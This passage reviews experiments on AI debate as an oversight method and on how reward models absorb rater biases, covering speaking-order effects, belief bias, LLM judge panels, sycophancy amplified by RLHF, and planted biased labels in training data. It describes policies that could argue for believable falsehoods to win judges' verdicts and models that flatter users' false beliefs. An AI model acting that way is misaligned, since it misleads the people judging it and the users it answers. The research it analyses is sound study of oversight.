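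They tested the premise in this stricter sense, using moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They asked four models each question several times, including in different wordings, and kept the 145 questions on which each model's answer stayed the same. They treated that answer as the model's belief. The models then debated one another, sometimes for their own answer and sometimes against it. No people took part. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates, and its decisions could not be checked because the questions had no correct answers.

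All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their own answer. Carro and colleagues read this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is hard, but a simpler explanation may be that the judge already agreed with those answers. In simultaneous debates on the same question, the judge chose the same answer about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating. The judge may have favoured the answers that the debaters also gave by default, since commercial assistants may lean the same way on questions such as whether to take a bribe.

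The same experiment produced the opposite result when a different LLM judge, GPT-5-chat, compared single arguments. Given two arguments by the same model, it tended to rate the one that opposed that model's own answer as clearer and more relevant. Judges could therefore reward different things when they label separate arguments than when they decide whole debates, even when the words come from the same debates. Both sets of judgments came from models, so it is only an inference that human labels would split the same way.

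### Who spoke first

Liu and colleagues also report a large effect of speaking order. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In unaltered debates the difference was larger, 75% compared with 32%. The researchers say they balanced the order, so its effect can be measured separately from which side was right.

They balanced it across stories, however, and not within them. Each story kept the same first speaker in all 17 of its debates.

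| Story | First speaker accused | Correct verdicts among participants who explained them | LLM judges correct in the unaltered debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | the culprit | 72% | 3 of 6 |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | the culprit | 66% | 2 of 6 |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | an innocent suspect | 29% | 3 of 6 |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | an innocent suspect | 51% | 5 of 6 |

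Comparing the two speaking orders therefore means comparing the mysteries about the quarterback and the necklace with those about the briefcase and the trophy. The figures would look the same if people found the second pair harder. The reported significance level (p < .001) is calculated as though each of the 369 participants had been randomly assigned a speaking order, but the order was set only four times, once per story. Even if order made no difference, there would be a one-in-six chance that the culprit's accuser spoke first in both of the two easiest stories.

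Participants sided with the first speaker 63% of the time in one pair of stories and 59% in the other. This could reflect a preference for whoever spoke first, but it could also have happened because the culprit was fairly obvious in two stories and the innocent suspect looked guilty in the other two. The briefcase and trophy stories were no harder for the LLM judges, but models may have order preferences of their own. This ambiguity mostly doesn't affect the main result about wording, because the researchers altered both sides of every story. But that result comes from only four stories, so the published interval probably understates how much the shift would vary with new ones.

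Carro and colleagues found a preference in the opposite direction. In their sequential debates, the second speaker answered the first within each round. The LLM judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of debaters, by margins far too large to be due to chance. The researchers attribute this to the second speaker having seen the opponent's latest argument and to no one being able to reply to the second speaker's final one.

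The two findings are compatible, since one comes from people trying to work out the facts of a case they had not read, and the other from a model judging questions of opinion. The first account may shape how people understand a mystery, while a model may give more weight to what it read last. Neither study tested these explanations.

In Irving and colleagues' original proposal, the last word is less of a problem because a debate isn't supposed to end while either agent thinks it can still change the judge's mind. In their example, two agents recommend holidays in Alaska and Bali. Bali looks better until one agent warns that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and looks better again once the other mentions the express passport service. Stopping at the warning would have favoured the agent who gave it. Experiments usually fix the number of turns, so someone has to go last. For example,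 *Bias in the Mirror* (Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis, 2024) measured how a model's opinions changed after a four-turn debate in which the second speaker always went last, so any change could include an effect of speaking last.

### Simultaneous turns and swapped transcripts

Simultaneous turns remove the second speaker's extra information. Both debaters write their speeches for a round without seeing each other's, then read each other's before the next round. Carro and colleagues report that most earlier debate experiments used simultaneous turns, including the one by Michael and colleagues.

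The judge still has to read one speech before the other, so experimenters also swap the transcript. They show it once with debater A's speech first in every round and once with debater B's first. Suppose that a judge would choose the correct side with probability p if order had no influence, and that appearing first adds d to a side's chances. The correct side wins with probability p + d when it appears first and p − d when it appears second. The average is

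½[(p + d) + (p − d)] = p

If p is 60% and d is 10 points, the correct side would win 70% of the time in one order and 50% in the other. The average of the two rates is p, and half their difference is d, the size of the order effect. This is exact only if appearing first helps both sides equally.

Experimenters can't swap the speeches in a sequential debate this way, because the second speaker's reply would appear before the argument it answers. Carro and colleagues could only rerun those debates with the other model opening. Rerunning them balances the advantage of speaking order between the models, but it also changes the speeches, so it doesn't show how the judge would have read the same words in a different order. They collected 24 verdicts per question from simultaneous debates, half of them on swapped transcripts, and 12 from sequential debates. To find the order effect in the detective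 stories, Liu and colleagues would have needed new debates for each story with the other side opening.

An LLM judge can read a debate in both speaking orders with no memory of the first reading, but a person will remember it. A developer using human raters would therefore show each order to half of them. Any preference the raters have for one speaking position then no longer always favours the same debater. It adds noise to the labels instead of bias, although it may still make any single label wrong.

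With simultaneous turns, neither debater can answer what the other writes in the last round, so either can make a false claim that goes unchallenged. Liu and colleagues barred new evidence from the rebuttals, which limited this risk, but a debater could still offer a new and misleading interpretation of the old evidence.

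## Prior beliefs, group decisions and whether debate makes people more accurate

Unlike the people who judged the detective stories, who had no view about the culprit before they read the debate, raters often already have a view about what they are reading. Someone who doubts that masks work may mark down an answer that recommends them, and a developer who sees only the label can't tell whether it reflects the answer's arguments or the rater's doubt. Psychologists call this belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. When many raters share a false belief, it biases the labels in one direction instead of adding random noise.

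Prior beliefs also make it hard to tell whether debate works. If 70% of judges choose the right answer after a debate, they may have learned a great deal or nothing, depending on how many would have chosen it anyway. Experimenters can have a separate group answer without a debate, or they can ask each judge before and after. Asking twice also shows who changed sides:

accuracy after = accuracy before + share corrected − share misled

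A debate that corrects 30% of judges and misleads another 30% leaves accuracy unchanged, as does a debate that changes nobody's mind. Asking judges for their answers both before and after the debate distinguishes these cases, but people who have committed to an answer may be slower to give it up.

The next two studies asked people for their verdicts before and after a debate and checked them against an answer key. Neither study trained a model on the verdicts.

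### COVID-19 claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 650 people in the United States about the pandemic. From these it selected 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. Participants judged whether claims were true, for instance that cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The correct answers came from journal articles.

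In the debates, one copy of GPT-4o argued for "true" and another for "false" over three rounds, and the participant could question both. In consultancy, one copy argued for a randomly assigned verdict. The models could cite reliable and unreliable web sources, which participants could not read for themselves. Each procedure produced 448 verdicts.

| Participants | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
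|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

According to the study's abstract, debate helped mainstream judges most, by 15.2 points. That figure is the gap between debate and consultancy, and about half of it arises because consultancy made these judges less accurate. Compared with their own starting points, both groups of judges gained about seven points from debate.

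Consultancy reduced accuracy most when the consultant disagreed with a mainstream judge, from 65.5% to 52.6%. Rahman and colleagues say that disagreement often triggers resistance, but their breakdown of the results suggests that these judges deferred too easily. Mainstream judges abandoned 60.5% of their right answers when a wrong consultant contradicted them, and 77.5% of their wrong answers when a right consultant did. They had been right in about two-thirds of these sessions, so a consultant who contradicted them was usually wrong. Sceptics abandoned fewer of their right answers (39.1%).

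Having an opposing debater seems to have protected people from this. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

However, the ten-point advantage over consultancy could be too high. Everyone did consultancy first, and the researchers then picked 51 of the 68 participants for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These people were only slightly more accurate than the consultancy group before the debates began, but they had practised and may have been harder to mislead.

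The study is also a weaker test of belief bias than its recruitment suggests, because sceptics started out almost as accurate as everyone else, and several of the claims, such as one about antibody levels in men and women, have little to do with whether someone trusts vaccines. The results show that debate can help people with sceptical beliefs, but they don't show how well it works when those beliefs lead people to the wrong answer.

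### Unfamiliar science and technology

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose questions on which a general belief would matter more. They analysed responses from 507 online participants on ten developments that most people know little about, such as exascale computing and mirror-image molecules.

Each participant first chose between a true and a false general belief, such as whether anyone has built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific statements, in this case that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so constrained an existing market, or that it funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated these statements over three rounds, and the participant chose again.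 A separate group questioned a single consultant instead.

| General belief | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| True | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| False | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |
| All | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.25% → 48.75% |

Among the 92 people in the debate group, those with the true general belief were 42 points more accurate than the others before the debate and 26 points more accurate after it. Debate weakened the influence of the false belief but didn't remove it. The overall gain in accuracy was statistically significant, but neither belief group's gain was significant on its own after correction for the number of tests.

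Consultancy misled about as many people as it corrected, yet the confidence of the 80 people in that group rose sharply, from 57.4 to 73.4 on a 100-point scale. Debate readers' confidence rose from 58.2 to 67.9. The difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy, about nine points, could still be due to chance in groups this small. Participants could also question the consultant but only read the debate, so the presence of an opponent was not the only difference between the two procedures.

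Another group's second question was about a different aspect of the same technology, to test whether a corrected belief would carry over. Accuracy was 50.6% before and 58.4% after. Carro and colleagues read this as a sign that the benefit transfers, but the 95% interval runs from 49% to 67%, so the benefit might not transfer at all.

The researchers wrote the statements, and no domain experts checked them. At least one statement they treated as false is partly true. The US government funded a supersonic airliner until Congress withdrew the money in 1971, so a participant who chose the research story was not entirely wrong.

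### How much of the gain is a return to chance

The debate group's starting accuracy of 41.3% was below the 50% expected from guessing. A group of guessers that starts low will tend to score closer to 50% when asked again, even if nobody has learned anything. A return to chance could explain up to 8.7 points of the 16.3-point gain. The remaining 7.6 points are also uncertain, because a score of 57.6% from 92 people has a margin of error of about ten points.

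The way participants switched answers suggests that they did learn something. Of the 54 who were wrong at first, 19 (35%) changed to the right answer, while only four of the 38 who were right (11%) changed to the wrong one. If people had just been guessing again, they would have switched at about the same rate in both directions.

Better evidence comes from two other groups in the same study, who also read a debate and answered alone before a group discussion.

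| Group | People | Correct before | Correct after debate | Corrected | Misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, then discussion with LLMs | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |
| All three combined | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 | 25 |

The combined group started close to 50%, so a return to chance can explain very little of its gain. Its final accuracy was above chance, even allowing for a margin of error of about five points. About ten points is probably a better estimate of what debate added than the reported 16. The group still got roughly four in ten verdicts wrong after the debate.

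### Confidence before and after

Debate helped least when people were confident in a wrong answer. In the COVID-19 study, it corrected 61.5% of wrong answers from judges whose starting confidence was below 40 out of 100, but only 33.3% from judges who started above 70. In the science study, participants who started with low confidence also gained about four points more, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

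Confidence after the debate was more useful. In the science study, 61.3% of verdicts were right in the sample used for this analysis. Accuracy was 74.0% among verdicts given with a confidence of at least 75. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy to 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the verdicts met it.

Liu and colleagues did not find this in the detective stories, where the most confident judges were right less than half the time. The difference may be due to what people could check. In one debate about supersonic flight, the side defending the true statement mentioned Concorde, which many readers will remember. The detective-story judges had nothing comparable to test the arguments against, so their confidence may have mostly reflected how convincing the debate sounded.

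The procedure also affected how well people's confidence matched the truth. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome. Lower is better, and anyone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. Keeping only the confident labels could therefore improve a dataset or make it worse, so a developer would first need to test the filter on questions with known answers.

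### Voting and discussion

The highest accuracy in the science study came from group votes calculated from individual answers. Carro and colleagues afterwards sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took each group's majority answer. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after. Giving more weight to confident members raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

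Much of this follows from the arithmetic of voting. If three people each have an independent probability p of being right, their majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

The formula's result is higher than p when p is above 50% and lower when p is below it. If each person is right 58.6% of the time, as in the combined group above, the formula gives 62.8%, almost exactly the plain vote's accuracy. The debate raised individual accuracy from just below 50% to above it, and voting amplified the change. The extra benefit from confidence weighting is less certain because it comes from two more correct groups out of 72.

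Voting also increased the effect of prior beliefs. Across the three sets of debate readers, 70% of those with the true general belief were right after the debate, compared with 44% of those with the false one. In plain votes, groups were right 83% of the time when most members held the true belief and 42% of the time when most held the false one.

Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. After reading the debate and giving a verdict, the 127 people in the discussion condition joined small online chats of three to ten minutes with a coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the chat and 62.2% after, while their confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. Another 105 people each discussed the question with two LLMs that argued for opposite statements. These participants were not told who or what they were talking to. Their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could be due to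 chance.

These participants had all just read the same arguments. Discussions might do better if they were longer or if people had read different things. For a similar task, though, these results support collecting separate verdicts and counting them, which also takes less effort than arranging a conversation.

### LLM judges and panels

LLM judges behaved differently on the same science questions. The five larger models were right 85% to 93% of the time before the debate, probably because their training data contained the facts. Debate clearly helped only GPT-5.2, whose accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

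The researchers imitated mistaken judges by writing a false general belief into the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. People who actually held the false belief had become more accurate. The researchers told each model to answer from the assigned viewpoint but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so the results may show how a model balances these two instructions more than how it responds to arguments.

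Prompting a model with someone's background and beliefs is also an unreliable way to imitate that person. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the background and pandemic beliefs of individual participants and had it judge the same claims. After debate, it agreed with the participants 66.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% without personal details. In a separate comparison, these persona-based judges were up to 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges, but greater accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a model reproduces a particular person's opinions well.

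Carro and colleagues also put LLM judges into panels of three or seven, with one more judge assigned to one belief than to the other. Uniform panels used only copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while diverse panels used judges from five models, with different demographic identities in their prompts. After the debate, the judges read one another's arguments and could change their answers.

| Panel | Correct minority judges who changed to the wrong answer | Wrong minority judges who changed to the correct answer |
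|---|---|---|
| Three, uniform | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven, uniform | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three, diverse | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven, diverse | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, judges with the correct answer yielded more often than judges with the wrong one. The reverse was true in diverse panels, although the difference was statistically clear only with seven judges. Discussion raised the accuracy of the seven-judge diverse panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. Requiring a uniform panel of three to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

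It isn't clear why diversity helped, because the researchers changed the models and the identities at the same time. Assigning false beliefs also worked least well in the diverse panels, so the mistaken judges there may have been easier to correct because they held those beliefs less strongly from the start.

When these models judged with a false belief in their prompt, they reported less confidence in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, so a rule that favours confident votes could promote errors.

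Adding judges helps little if they make the same mistakes. In *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), small models were given the reference answer and marked other answers as correct or incorrect. The best single judge was right about 89.6% of the time. A majority vote among three of the top judges added only 0.06 points, whereas fully independent errors would have raised accuracy to about 97%. Debate among the judges lowered accuracy in every configuration tested.

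A related problem is bandwagon bias, the tendency to side with a reported majority. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had LLM judges compare pairs of answers, then added a line to the prompt claiming that most people favoured one of them, and counted how often the verdict stayed the same. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model judging alone kept 72.8% of its verdicts. After one round of debate with a critic prompted to disagree, it kept between 64.2% and 72.1%, depending on the critic model. Further rounds made little difference.

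Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies the bias. But their measure counts every changed verdict, including changes away from the supposed majority. Consistency also fell when they changed the order or length of the answers, so debate may simply have made the judge's verdicts less stable. Verdicts were more consistent when a separate model read several independent judgments and then gave its own verdict.

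The majority in this test was only a sentence in a prompt, while the panels faced an actual majority. The judges were models in both cases.

### What the debaters knew

Earlier experiments gave mixed results, and Carro and colleagues sort them by whether the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates without full access to the information did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) gave the debaters a text hidden from the judge, and debate outperformed consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also hid the text, and its human judges reached up to 88% accuracy, according to Rahman and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues (2024) studied LLM judges and found that when nothing was hidden from them, debate did not consistently beat answering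 directly. Elasky and colleagues later found a benefit only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors.

The newer results mostly fit this pattern. The COVID-19 debaters had sources that the participants couldn't read. The science debaters had no such sources, but a large language model can supply far more information about exascale computing than most people have, and people gained from reading its arguments. The larger LLM judges could already answer most of the questions and gained little.

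Even when debaters know more than the judge, the judge probably still needs a way to tell a true argument from an invented one, such as the verified quotations that Michael and colleagues supplied or a fact the judge already knows. In the detective-story debates, the judges never saw the stories and did no better than guessing.

Debate can raise judges' average accuracy while leaving them easily swayed by persuasive wording, and the average can hide this effect. Judges in the combined science group were right 58.6% of the time after a plainly worded debate, and persuasive wording moved verdicts by 8.6 points in the detective stories. If both figures applied to the same judges, they would be right about 67% of the time when the truthful side used persuasive wording and 50% when the other side did. An experiment that gave the wording to each side equally often would still report an average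 of 58.6%. This calculation is only an illustration, because the figures come from different people judging different material.

Training would upset the balance between the two sides. Carro and colleagues note that their debaters argued for fixed statements, so the results describe average cases, not the worst claims a debater might choose. A policy free to choose its claims could look for falsehoods that judges already find believable. After the science debates, people with the false general belief picked the false statement 56% of the time, which is close enough to 50% that the difference could be due to chance. If verdicts like these were the reward, a policy would gain little or nothing by defending the truth.

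## How a reward model learns the raters' biases

A reward model learns only from the raters' choices. A preference label doesn't record whether the rater chose an answer for its accuracy or its length, so a model that predicts the choices well will give higher scores for both.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. Each answer has a score, r, and the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

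P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Conversely, if raters prefer A with probability p, the gap between the scores is log(p / (1 − p)), known as the log odds.

Training adjusts the reward model to make this loss as small as possible over N labelled pairs:

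loss = −(1/N) Σ log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is low when the answers raters chose score well above the ones they rejected, whether or not the chosen answers are correct. Suppose the model gives a score of 1 to the gem trace that ends in 595, and a score of 0 to the trace that ends in 560, which is wrong. If the rater chose 595, this pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If the rater chose 560, it adds 1.31, and training raises the wrong trace's score.

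Most datasets have only one label for each pair. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that estimating the true preference rate for a single pair to within ten percentage points would take 28 to 97 labels for rates between 30% and 70%, depending on the confidence required. A reward model can learn from one label per pair because it combines evidence from different pairs. For example, it can learn how much raters like headings from thousands of unrelated questions where only one of the two answers had them.

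### Why more labels don't remove a cue

Suppose that raters respond to an answer's quality, q, and also to a cue, c, such as its length. The score that best predicts their choices is then

r = q + b·c

where b is the weight raters give the cue. When two answers are equally good, the gap between their scores is b times the difference in the cue. Setting b to zero would remove the bias, but it would also make the model worse at predicting the labels, so training has no reason to do it.

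For example, suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 58.6% of the time. With 100 such labels, the margin of error is about ten points, so the preference could be due to chance. With 10,000 labels, the margin is one point, so raters almost certainly favour length. More labels bring the model's estimate closer to 58.6% rather than to the 50% expected from raters with no length preference.

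In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a version of this for answers that agree with a user's false belief. They assume unlimited labels and a reward model flexible enough to assign any scores. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones exactly when the raters' average log odds favour agreement. If the choices fit only approximately, agreeing answers still score higher as long as the bias outweighs the error in the fit.

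When log odds are averaged, a few errors that raters firmly reject can offset many mild preferences for agreement. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth. They favour agreement in nine of the ten pairs, but the average log odds are slightly negative (−0.09), so correction scores higher on average.

The weight b is usually spread across a neural network where nobody can read it, but in some reward models it can be read directly. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward built from named behaviours, each with its own coefficient. The researchers fitted it to the choices of Gemma, an LLM following a constitution that explicitly discourages sycophancy, yet the coefficient for sycophancy came out positive. The result shows that a bias can enter the reward despite written instructions, but because the labels came from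 a model, it doesn't show that human raters had the bias.

Selecting the clearest labels may not reduce bias either. Lin and colleagues suggest keeping the pairs to which a first reward model gives very different scores, because GPT-4's repeated judgments agreed more often on those pairs. This should reduce noise, but if the first model already rewards length, a large difference in length will produce a large difference in score, and the filter could keep the pairs most affected by the bias.

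### How training enlarges a small gap

A weak preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the policy. Liu and colleagues ran detective-story debates in which persuasive wording moved people's verdicts by 8.6 points. If the same shift applied to raters who would otherwise be evenly split, they would choose the persuasive wording 58.6% of the time. A reward model that learned this preference exactly would score the persuasive wording higher by log(0.586 / 0.414), or about 0.35.

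The policy is trained to earn a high average score minus λ times its divergence from the starting model, which is the KL penalty. The policy that does best under this rule has a known form:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ)

Here π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x. Training multiplies this probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If two answers are equally good and differ only in wording, training multiplies the odds of the favoured wording by exp(0.35 / λ).

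| λ | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers with the favoured wording, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 59% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 67% | 18% |
| 0.2 | 5.7 | 85% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 32 | 97% | 78% |
| 0.05 | about 1,000 | 99.9% | 99% |

Suppose the policy starts out using both versions equally often. With λ at 1, training leads it to use the wording as often as raters chose it. With λ at 0.1, it uses the wording almost every time, even though four in ten raters would have chosen the plain version. These values of λ apply only to scores on this scale, because multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing λ by ten.

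A large enough difference in quality can outweigh the cue. Suppose the plain answer is slightly better, and people who ignored the wording would choose it 55% of the time. That is a quality gap of 0.20, too small to offset the cue's 0.35, so with λ at 0.1 training still multiplies the odds of the worse answer by about four. If they would choose the plain answer 70% of the time, the quality gap is 0.85 and training favours the better answer. A cue therefore matters most when raters see little difference in quality. This includes questions they can't check, where the real difference may be large.

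The example assumes that the reward model gives the wording the same bonus on every prompt and that training reaches the ideal policy, which real training only approximates. Liu and colleagues didn't train a reward model on their verdicts, so converting the 8.6 points to a score is also an inference.

Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of the effect with public reward models. They used factual questions on which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first one. For each question, they scored 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistaken view and 64 that corrected it. The answers that endorsed the mistaken view scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. As a substitute for stronger training, they then took N answers from a model and kept the highest-scoring one. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had scored higher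 and decreased on the others.

A reward model can therefore make a policy more sycophantic on some questions and less on others, and an average over all prompts could hide both changes. The experiment doesn't show whether the preference for agreement came from human raters.

### Where reward models and people disagree

So far, we have assumed that the reward model copies its raters accurately. Audits suggest that real reward models can also exaggerate a cue that people barely favour, or reward one that people dislike.

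Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features of answers: length, structure such as lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each, they collected 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other so that both would contain any side effects of rewriting. Four open reward models scored the pairs, and three people judged each pair by majority vote. The judges were paid participants for four of the features and the researchers themselves for vagueness.

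The reward models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did. They preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in only 33.7%. They preferred the version with jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. They chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did.

The result for length seems to contradict the PRISM data, in which people gave longer answers higher ratings. But GPT-4o had instructions to lengthen the answer and change nothing else, so much of the extra text was padding. People may like the content that longer answers usually have and dislike extra words without it. The rewrites didn't always change only the length, though. In the published example, the longer answer about exercise also mentions jogging, a daily target of 30 minutes and a stress hormone, and its prose is stiffer, so some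 people may have disliked the prose more than the length.

These percentages can also make a weak human preference look much stronger in the model, because they count which answer scored higher and ignore by how much. A reward model that had accurately learned a 58.6% preference for a cue would score the favoured version slightly higher every time, and the audit figure would be 100%. This exaggeration can't explain the result for length, where most people preferred the shorter version and the models usually preferred the longer one.

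The human comparison is noisy as well. The reported agreement rate implies that all three people made the same choice in only about one in six of the length pairs that had a majority. Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, but in some of those cases a different three people might have reversed the majority. The 26-point gap between how often people and models preferred longer answers is too large for this noise to explain easily.

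### Traces in the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from Skywork, the collection used to train all four reward models. When only one answer was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. They describe the labels as human, but Skywork combines several datasets, and models may have supplied some of them.

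Length bias is harder to trace to the training data. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* that rejected answers in Skywork average 707 tokens (words or parts of words) including the prompt, while chosen answers average 623. Yet a standard reward model trained on Skywork tended to score longer answers higher on a separate benchmark, with a correlation of 0.533. Some of that correlation may be justified, if the longer answers in the benchmark were better, and a few very long rejected answers could distort the Skywork averages. Even so, a developer can't rule out length bias in a reward model by checking that the training labels favour short answers.

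A reward model can learn a bias from very few labels. Li and colleagues started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI feedback, and planted two kinds of false label. In 0.7% of the training pairs, an answer in bold was labeled better than the same answer in plain text, and in 1.4%, an answer laid out as a list was labeled better than the same answer without the list format. The reward model trained on this data preferred bold text in 89.0% of test pairs and lists in 92.5%.

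Around 500 pairs could have this effect because the answers in each pair differed only in bold text and the labels always favoured the same side. In ordinary pairs, the answers also differ in content, so they provide much weaker evidence about how much bold text alone affects the preference. The planted labels were more consistent than human raters would be, so the experiment shows how sensitive reward models are to such pairs, not how strong the bias is in human data.

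Benchmarks for reward models can contain the same cues. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for features that separate chosen from rejected answers in RewardBench 2, a benchmark of human preferences. Without instructions to look for particular biases, the search identified length and formatting, and in the maths questions it found that a teacherly opening was rewarded over correctness. A reward model could get some of these comparisons right by relying on the cue, which would raise its score even though it had learned a bias.

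### Training on counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the biases with extra training pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original label. They then trained the reward model on 500 to 1,000 examples in which the answer with jargon, for instance, was the rejected one.

To build these pairs, a developer must be able to name the feature, detect it and add it. They must also know that the reward model overvalues it, because the pairs teach the model to treat the feature as a sign of a bad answer rather than as irrelevant.

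The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.7 percentage points for vagueness and 17.0 for jargon. For length, it fell by 3.4 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0. It rose by 4.7 points for structure and 3.8 for sycophancy, although both changes could be due to chance. The models' preference for structure had already matched people's, so there was little to correct. Scores on RewardBench, an earlier benchmark for reward models, hardly changed. The researchers didn't train a policy with the corrected models, so any effect on its answers is unknown.

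### Penalties for length, format and agreement

A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each token, so the developer only has to count tokens and choose the amount. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes a correction that relies on similar counts, including those of paragraph breaks, bold markers and exclamation marks.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested what else a length penalty changes. They trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with and without the penalty, and repeated each run four times. They used a later Skywork version as the reward model and no new human labels.

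| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but it also made the policy less accurate and more confident. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty caused both changes. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the policy shortened its answers by dropping hedges, which the reward model could treat as confidence. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so a developer who checked only that test and the word count would have concluded that the correction worked.

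They also prove, more generally, that tests on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a correction removed a bias, moved it to another cue or went too far, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. After the correction, the policy writes different answers, which the fixed set may not represent. The developer has to train a policy, or at least select answers with the corrected reward model, and then measure quality and other cues in the results. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported data to rule out a shift to another cue. For five of them, quality fell in at least one setting.

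A correction can also look successful because opposite biases cancel out. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method that adjusts scores for length after training. It reduced the average correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers to a set of general prompts. But when they compared answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers. On maths problems, all five favoured longer ones.

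Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest sycophancy penalty that keeps a policy from agreeing with false beliefs more often after training than before. They did not test it in training. The penalty requires a detector for agreement and a way to identify the prompts that contain a false belief. This is demanding, because a developer who could recognise every false belief would have much less need for raters. *From Constitutions to Control* uses a simpler rule that prevents the coefficient for sycophancy from being positive, which made the model less sensitive to users' stated opinions. But a developer can only apply this rule to a reward that lists sycophancy as a separate behaviour.

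### Removing information about the cue

The method proposed by Li and colleagues in December 2025 uses mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. It trains the reward model to predict preferences while making its internal representation reveal as little as possible about the cue:

maximise I(preference; prompt and answers) − w · I(preference; cue)

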